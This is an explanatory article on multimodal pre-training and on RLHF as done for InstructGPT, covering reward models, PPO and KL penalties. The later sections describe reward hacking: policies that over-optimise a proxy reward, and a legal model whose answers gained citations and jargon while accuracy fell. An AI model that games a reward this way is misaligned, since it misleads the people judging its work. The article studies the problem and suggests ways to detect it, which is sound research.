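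### Mixing images and text early

The best-known argument for early mixing comes from an experiment in *Kimi K2.5*. The Kimi Team trained three versions of a model with the same total amounts of text and vision data. The first received images from the start, the second from halfway through training, and the third only in the last fifth. The later starts needed a higher share of vision data to fit in the same amount. Once introduced, it made up 10% of the tokens for the first version, 20% for the second, and 50% for the third.

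| Vision starts at | Vision share from then on | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The early start scored highest in five of the six columns and was 0.1 points behind the best score in the sixth. The gaps between the earliest and latest starts are 4.8 points for visual reasoning and 4.2 for reading text, but 1.6 for visual knowledge and less than a point for text reasoning and code. Each cell holds a single score with no margin of error, so the smallest differences may be noise, and their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any one of them.

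The experiment can't show whether the timing or the ratio is responsible. Perhaps images help more when they are introduced early. Or perhaps a mix that is half images disrupts the model, and starting late with 10% images would have worked just as well, although the model would then have seen much less vision data. The Kimi Team recommends both early mixing and a low ratio, which is reasonable as a practical recipe.

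The Kimi Team started the joint training of the released Kimi K2.5 from a checkpoint near the end of Kimi K2's pre-training, so the model did not follow the first row of this table. Kimi K2 is a text model trained on 15 trillion tokens in total. The joint run added about 15 trillion tokens of text and vision, mixed at a constant ratio, so vision data entered about halfway through the two runs combined. A short connector-only stage came before the joint run, as in LLaVA. The model's strong results therefore show that a very long joint run works well on top of a text model, but they provide little evidence about joint training from scratch.

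Two other studies varied when vision training began, but held different things fixed. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, used models of 2.3 billion parameters that both read and generate images. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, starting with 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of plain text and continuing with an even mix of text and vision. The longer the text phase, the worse the models did on general questions about images, on documents and charts, and at generating images. Text scores improved a little with a longer text phase, but the gain had mostly levelled off by 600 billion tokens. Because the ratio of text to vision in the mix was constant, a later start also meant less vision data, with 100 billion tokens for the latest start and 500 billion for the earliest. That difference alone would be expected to lower visual scores.

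Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, found that it was best to add images late in text training, but before it ended. They took a 1.4-billion-parameter text model at several points in its training on 4.3 trillion tokens, and trained each version on another 28 billion tokens, 10% of them image captions. Visual and text scores both rose with the amount of earlier text training, until 80% of that training was done. The 80% model also beat one that started from the finished text model, by an average of 2% over six tasks.

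This result does not necessarily contradict Kimi's, because the comparisons are quite different. The model that saw images from the start was trained on 28 billion tokens in total, while the 80% model was trained on more than a hundred times as many. The 80% model's better performance is therefore almost no evidence about when to add images to a run of a given length.

The learning rate may explain the drop at 100%. This number sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it over the run so that the model settles. By the end it is too low for the model to learn a new kind of input, so Keh and colleagues had to raise it again before adding images. Raising it can undo some of the settling. At 80% they could continue training without raising it. As they point out, the 100% model differs from the others in both its learning-rate schedule and its starting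 point, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Changes along with the start | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Total text and total vision data | Share of vision in the mix | 0% |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Total data, share of vision in the mix | Amount of vision data | 0% for most visual tests |
| Keh and colleagues | Length and mix of the image-text stage | Amount of earlier text training, learning rate at 0% and 100% | 80% |

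The Meta and Oxford researchers ran another experiment that better isolates the effect of when image training begins. They took text models already trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens and trained each on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half of them vision tokens. Image tokens passed through separate feed-forward networks (the small networks that follow attention in each layer), which started from random parameters in every model. Models with more prior text training had weaker activity in their image networks, and a smaller share of the attention from their text tokens went to the image. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a mature text model can often guess the answer from the words, so training puts less pressure on it to use the image.

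This mechanism is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that models can produce many of the digits in a document without seeing it. The evidence is still indirect because it comes from activity inside the network, and weaker activations can carry the same information as strong ones. The shift in attention is stronger evidence than the weaker activations.

The same group also tested doing the kinds of training one after another. They split 1 trillion tokens into a text stage, an image-reading stage and an image-generating stage, and tried all six orders. None matched joint training on the visual tasks. Repeating earlier data in the later stages at a rate of 12.5% helped only slightly.

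For a developer training from scratch anyway, including a modest share of images from the beginning seems the better choice, since it did not measurably reduce text performance in the Kimi experiment. The case for discarding a finished text model and starting again is much weaker, because none of these studies compares the few points that might be gained with the cost of a second pre-training run. Shapourian and colleagues add that early mixing needs far more image-text data and can make the first part of training unstable.

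### Loss of text ability

Training on images can make a model worse at text. The simplest check is to run the same text benchmarks on the multimodal model and the text model it came from. Researchers also measure the loss on text the model hasn't trained on, or the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

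In the Kimi Team's runs that added images midway or late in training, text scores dipped when the images were introduced and then gradually recovered. The runs with images from the start had no such dip. A developer who tests shortly after adding images will therefore overestimate the permanent damage, and one who stops training at that point will be left with the lower text scores.

The answer also depends on what a joint run is compared with. Text performance hardly drops when images are added to the same amount of text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that extra visual tokens barely changed text perplexity, which improved slightly on one set of texts and worsened slightly on another. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, counting both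 the visual tokens and the text around them. The average over 16 text benchmarks was about the same with and without the multimodal data.

But the extra tokens cost computing, and a text-only model could have used it too. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how much total computing a mixed run needs to reach the same loss on text as a text-only run:

C = (1 + r) · Γ · C₀

C₀ is the computing for the text-only run, and r is the number of multimodal tokens per text token. Γ is the computing spent on text in the mixed run, as a fraction of C₀. If multimodal data taught the model nothing about plain text, Γ would be 1, and the developer would pay in full for every added token. The fitted values are lower:

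| Multimodal tokens per text token (r) | Γ | Extra computing for equal text loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% |

At r = 0.3, for example, 1.3 × 0.899 is 1.169. The multimodal data replaces some of the plain text, but it is a poor substitute. These figures come from curves fitted to fairly small models, with at most 3 billion parameters used per token, and the fit assumes that the loss falls at the same rate towards the same floor in every mix. They therefore give only a rough estimate of the overhead of adding vision, which is noticeable but not large.

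The images themselves may not harm a model's performance on text. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at six sizes on identical text in an identical order. One model in each pair received real images, while the other received the same blank vector in place of every visual token, which kept the sequences the same length. On plain text, the two losses never differed by more than about 0.13%, and the averages over 15 text benchmarks stayed close together. The images did have an effect on text that accompanied pictures, where the blanks raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% at the largest. With real images, the largest model also did better on some spatial puzzles posed purely in words, such as finding a route.

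In these models, adding vision seems to weaken text performance because some of the computing goes to image positions and to a different kind of text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that text scores fell slightly as the share of captioned images grew, and gives a similar explanation, that captions are unlike ordinary prose. A model that trains on many captions gets better at short descriptions and has fewer steps to practise anything else.

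Competition for parameters can add to the problem, at least in models that also generate images. The Meta and Oxford group trained small models on simplified text and pictures of plain backgrounds. When text and images shared all the parameters, perplexity on text was 0.27 higher than in a model trained without images. When text and images had separate feed-forward networks and shared the other parameters, it was 0.21 lower. With ordinary photographs, however, perplexity was 0.075 higher than in the text-only model even with separate feed-forward networks.

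Shapourian and colleagues use a lighter version of this separation. They add small sets of parameters that are active only at visual tokens, partly to preserve more of the model's original language ability. Training still updates the shared parameters, so this reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

The most common protection is to keep plain text in the training mix. Starting from their 80% checkpoint, Keh and colleagues varied the share of image data. Increasing it improved visual scores and lowered text scores, but when the mix contained no plain text, both fell sharply. A small share of image data, however, slightly improved text scores, though 1% was too little to help with vision. They recommend 10% to 20% visual tokens for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their 79-million-parameter models did better with a larger share, so the recommendation probably doesn't carry over to much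 larger models either.

The balance also depends on how the loss weights long and short samples. If every token counts equally, a text document of 10,000 tokens has a hundred times the weight of a 100-token caption. The two have the same weight if every sample counts equally. The Qwen Team switched from weighting samples equally to weighting them by the square root of their length, which would make the ratio in this example ten to one. The team reports that the change improved results on images without hurting those on text.

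NVIDIA took another precaution with Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. After the vision-heavy training, it merged the model's parameters with those of the earlier checkpoint, in which only the connector had been trained. This moved the parameters part of the way back towards those of the original language model.

With such measures, a model can retain its text ability well. According to the Qwen Team, the largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. This result rules out serious damage to text ability, but it doesn't show that training on images improves it, because Qwen3-VL was trained on about two trillion more tokens, many of them plain text, and had its own post-training.

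### Teaching the model to answer questions about images

To train a model to answer questions about images, developers need examples of good answers, and in 2023 there were few. The LLaVA developers generated them with GPT-4, using text input only. They took photographs for which people had already written several captions and drawn boxes around the objects. They gave GPT-4 the captions, a list of the objects with their coordinates, and a few hand-written examples of the desired output. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as though it could see the picture.

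For a photo of two dogs and a frisbee, the input might be five short captions about dogs playing in a park and three sets of coordinates. That is enough to write a question about how many dogs there are or which one is closer to the frisbee. The developers asked for three types of text: conversations, detailed descriptions, and questions that take some reasoning. During training, LLaVA received the photo itself instead of the captions and coordinates. Training on instructions about pictures in this way became known as visual instruction tuning.

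The method is cheap and produces fluent, varied answers, but GPT-4 had only the captions and boxes to work from. If no caption mentions the colour of a collar, the examples will either leave it out or contain a guess. A wrong guess trains the model to state something the image doesn't support. These errors are hard to filter out afterwards without a model that can process images.

By 2025 such models existed, and the Qwen Team used them heavily. The fine-tuning set for Qwen3-VL has about 1.2 million samples. A third are text only, and the rest pair text with images or video. The team used Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, to screen out requests whose answers were hard to check and to rewrite ambiguous ones. Simple rules then removed repetitive or incomplete answers, and reward models scored the rest. For questions about images, the scoring emphasized whether the answer interpreted the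 picture correctly. The team trained on the data once with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then again with some much longer ones, including whole textbooks and two-hour videos.

For the versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before answering, the team built a separate set of problems, roughly half text-only and half visual. It gave the visual mathematics problems to a text model without the pictures and discarded those it solved. Many geometry problems restate the whole diagram in words, so a model training on them can solve them while ignoring the image. The experiments on late mixing also suggest that models can learn to ignore images.

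The filter may still let through problems that don't need the picture. The text model answered without extended reasoning, so a stronger one might solve some of the problems that remained. Others may have remained just because they were hard, even though the picture adds nothing. Still, the check takes little compute, and any developer with a competent text model can copy it.

When instruction data is added also seems to matter. Keh and colleagues found that mixing it into the image-text pre-training made their models worse. Adding it afterwards improved the visual scores for up to four passes through the data, but slightly worsened performance on text.

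### Fine-tuning on text alone

The Kimi Team used only text in the supervised fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5. It wanted the model to use tools on images, for example to crop a region or measure an object, but good examples of such work are scarce, while text-only examples of work with code are plentiful. The fine-tuning data therefore represented image operations as ordinary program code. After this training, the model could use code to locate and count objects in real images, but it sometimes ignored an image it needed. The team addressed this problem with later reinforcement learning.

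The team's explanation is that joint pre-training had already tied images and words closely together, so a skill learned in text carries over to pictures. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on text and images gave much worse results on visual tasks with tools than fine-tuning on text alone. But the team says its visual examples may not have been good enough. If so, the result reflects poor visual data, and good visual data might have done better than either. The team gives no scores for the comparison, so it is difficult to say more.

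In a related finding, the Qwen Team reports that training its smaller models to imitate a stronger model on text alone improved their reasoning on visual tasks as well. Unlike the Kimi Team, it did this text training after fine-tuning the models on images.

Microsoft tested the idea with numbers in July 2026. It used small models made for the purpose, not Mage-VL itself. Both versions trained on the same basic image-text data and finished with reinforcement learning on visual problems. In between, one went through standard visual instruction tuning. The other had text-only mathematics and code instead, in an equal number of tokens, which Microsoft mixed into the basic stage. These are the average scores after reinforcement learning:

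| Tests | Text-only instruction data | Visual instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images (9) | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Mathematics and other reasoning (9) | 41.3 | 33.4 |
| Reading text and charts (4) | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| Diagrams and counting (2) | 56.9 | 50.5 |
| All 24 | 54.3 | 49.0 |

The text-only version scored higher than the other version on 19 of the 24 tests, and it reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other version took 4,415. Even before reinforcement learning, the text-only version averaged 48.4, almost as much as the other version did afterwards. The gap was 27 points on one test of describing charts, but without that test the text-only version's average advantage would still be 4.4 points.

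The result is striking for models with so little visual training, but the two versions differed in the subject of their data as well as in whether it had pictures. The text-only version was trained on mathematics and code, and the other mostly on general questions about images. The text-only version did much better on mathematical reasoning and barely better on general questions, as the difference in subject would predict. To test the effect of the pictures, Microsoft would have had to compare training on written mathematics problems with training on equally good illustrated ones. Microsoft suspects that visual instruction tuning makes a model forget some of its textual reasoning, but all 24 tests involve images, so they don't measure that directly.

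The text-only version scored lower on five tests, three of which were built from photographs of everyday scenes. The largest gap, 55.7 against 62.7, was on one of those three, and reinforcement learning made the score on that test worse. Written problems offer little practice in picking out visual details such as a small road sign.

How well text-only fine-tuning works probably depends on how much the model has already learned about images. Before its text-only fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 had trained jointly on trillions of text and image tokens, including screenshots, documents and marked positions of objects. LLaVA's first stage changed only the connector, so the language model had not yet been trained on images. Text-only fine-tuning at that point would leave all the learning about images to the connector. Microsoft's models fall between these cases, and their weakness on photographs suggests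 that visual examples could still have helped them. Text-only fine-tuning is also doubtful for tasks with no natural equivalent in text, such as drawing a box around an object, unless pre-training has covered them.

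## Reinforcement learning from human comparisons

Once supervised fine-tuning has taught a model to answer requests, developers can use RLHF to train it to favour better answers over worse ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented example. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a reward model on preference data is still the most common way to obtain a learned reward.

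### Instructions and labellers

The developer first has to define what counts as a good answer. OpenAI asked its labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. For instance, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer says that she did not, rather than that the reason is unclear.

The instructions also have to rank the criteria, because they can conflict. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Because the training data favoured helpfulness, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

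OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and researchers compared the results with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said which groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech about. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average rating of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

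Low agreement between researchers and labellers is the first sign of a problem with human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found that an author and a labeller picked the same best answer out of four only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, Ziegler and colleagues' results are 25% and 17%, and Stiennon and colleagues' result is 54%.

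Labellers may disagree because the instructions are unclear or because careful people differ on the question. Researchers can find out which by labelling the same items themselves. On the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, so better instructions could have improved agreement only a little. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Labellers can agree often and still label badly, since they may all rely on the same shortcut.

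### Demonstrations, samples and rankings

Labellers then write example answers, called demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI also had them write most of the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Later stages used prompts that customers had sent to early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per customer.

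| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after the first pass, which normally means a model is memorising its data. But reward scores and human ratings kept improving with further passes, so OpenAI chose the final version by reward score rather than by loss.

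The developer then samples several answers to each prompt for people to compare. Most of InstructGPT's answers came from the fine-tuned models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues also included summaries written by people. The source of the answers matters because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. If labellers often declare ties, the samples are probably too similar for the reward model to learn much from them.

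InstructGPT's labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7, noted problems such as invented facts, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Rankings also avoid the problem that one labeller may give a 5 where another would give a 6.

Length can distort the rankings. Labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries, but the models' summaries were also longer. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference fell by about 5 percentage points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the comparisons.

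### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. To connect these scores with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B as:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

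Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and σ is the sigmoid function from the SigLIP loss. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice:

Loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first answer is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose that answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards each other much harder than it pushes them apart in the first.

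The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. OpenAI therefore shifted all the scores so that the demonstrations had an average score of zero.

The scores reflect how consistently people prefer an answer, which can differ from how much better it is. If 95% of labellers prefer an answer without a typing error, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If only 60% prefer an answer without an invented fact, because some labellers don't notice it, the difference is 0.4. The reward for fixing the typing error is then about seven times as large, although the invented fact is more serious.

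Pairs from the same ranking also overlap. With nine answers, each appears in eight pairs, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together and averaging their losses. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable.

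Developers test a reward model on comparisons it wasn't trained on, preferably made by different labellers. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices in the new group, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Accuracy near 50% would be no better than guessing, but perfect accuracy is impossible when people disagree. If labellers agree with each other 72.6% of the time, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual labeller only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

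### Optimising the policy

Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of the following quantity, where x is the prompt, y the policy's answer and r(x, y) the reward model's score:

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The logarithm of their ratio is positive when training has made the answer more likely. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

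Suppose β is 0.1. An answer with a reward of 2.3 and a log-ratio of 12 has a net score of 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1. Another with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5 scores higher, at 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, despite its lower reward. A log-ratio of 12 means that the answer has become about 160,000 times as likely, although in a 200-token answer this takes an increase of only about 6% per token. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the net scores would be 2.06 and 1.90, and the first answer would score higher.

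Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT, penalty weights of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, and training has to work out which tokens earned it. A second network, the value network, estimates after each token what the final reward is likely to be. If the estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.3 after a token, that token gets credit for 0.5. More exactly, the credit for one step is:

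δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

Here V_t is the estimate before token t, and r_t is any reward or penalty received at that token. The advantage A_t combines this step with later ones, which usually count less the further away they are. A positive advantage means the answer turned out better than expected from that point.

The method that OpenAI used to update the policy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Generating answers is expensive, so a developer wants to take several training steps on each batch. But the policy changes with every step, and the answers gradually stop being representative of what it would write. PPO therefore limits how much the policy can gain from moving away from the version that wrote the batch:

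L = average of min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the answer was written. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage, training gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.24. If the advantage is negative, training gains nothing by lowering it below 0.16. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a token with a negative advantage has somehow risen to 0.30, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so training still pushes the probability back down.

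Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39. These policies were tiny compared with language models. In RLHF, developers use clipping and a KL penalty together, because clipping limits only the change within each batch, and small changes can add up over many batches.

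InstructGPT's policy generated about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, in batches of 512. The procedure needs four networks: the policy, the fine-tuned model used to compute the penalty, the reward model and the value network. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the value network requires extra memory and computation, and that its errors can make training on long answers unstable. Yang and colleagues report that methods without a value network, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now dominate.

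The main sign of trouble at this stage is that the reward keeps rising while people's ratings of the answers stay flat or fall. The developer can see this only if they keep collecting ratings during training.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

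InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

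InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the average toxicity scores of the largest models were almost the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. So the training made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Two tests of social bias showed no clear improvement.

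Some of the remaining mistakes can be traced to the labels. One InstructGPT response stated that there was no way to predict accurately what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. It also generated theories about why people should eat socks after meditating, perhaps because few training prompts contained false premises.

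Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they also trained the model at each step to assign higher probability to passages from GPT-3's pre-training data, using eight times as many passages as answers. This doubled the training time. InstructGPT is the version trained this way. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, and higher is better.

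| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-English translation | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
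| | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The added text reversed most of the damage from reinforcement learning, and the model even beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It helped little on DROP without worked examples, where most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Some of that loss may be due to answer format, because DROP measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference and so gives a correct full sentence a low score. This would explain why the fine-tuned model matches GPT-3 once the prompt includes examples of answers in the expected format.

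In tests on the smallest model, OpenAI raised the KL penalty coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, but the benchmark scores still did not recover and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities that those prompts rarely use.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model can be right about most answers and still misdirect training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which a model initially writes with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, but only 60% of the reward depends on quality, while 40% depends on an irrelevant feature.

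Suppose only the rare third answer has this feature, in full. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the following:

| Policy | Good answer | Middling answer | Poor answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
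| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation mostly replaces middling answers with good ones. Stronger optimisation produces more of the poor answers that earn even higher reward but were at first too rare to matter. The reward rises throughout, but quality rises and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

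Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human ratings would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human raters. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

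They used two kinds of optimisation. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

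Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight. α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. It is back to its starting level at d = 12.2, a divergence of about 148. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

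Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not over-optimise more.

The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point but, surprisingly, did not change the gold score at any given distance. The effect was much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. The finding is compatible with InstructGPT's results, in which a moderate penalty worked best, since it helps to stop at the right distance.

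Errors in the proxy can make gains in quality look larger than they are, or cause quality to fall. If the proxy is the true score plus random noise, choosing high scorers partly selects for noise that raised their scores. When the true scores and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute declines mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

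Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers should help with this second problem. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. This assumes that every round works as well as the first, which the researchers did not test. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, because the gold model is right by definition.

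### What later work found

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in the score is better established than the exact formula.

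Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s:

Gain ≤ s √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s lies only about s√(2 ln N) above the average.

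They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 11%. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, but both curves flatten similarly. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and none of the labels came from people.

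*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimising against a proxy can make quality rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour answers that optimisation can reach. A proxy that scores every answer exactly one point too high does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

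The legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have declined immediately. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader judging by appearance might have thought they had improved. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests, whatever its reward score.

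### Whose preferences the labels record

Ouyang and colleagues say that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a specific group, and they don't claim it was the right group. Labellers chose the preferred answers by following instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who also settled doubtful cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for much of the project these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Labellers couldn't see what a customer wanted an answer for.

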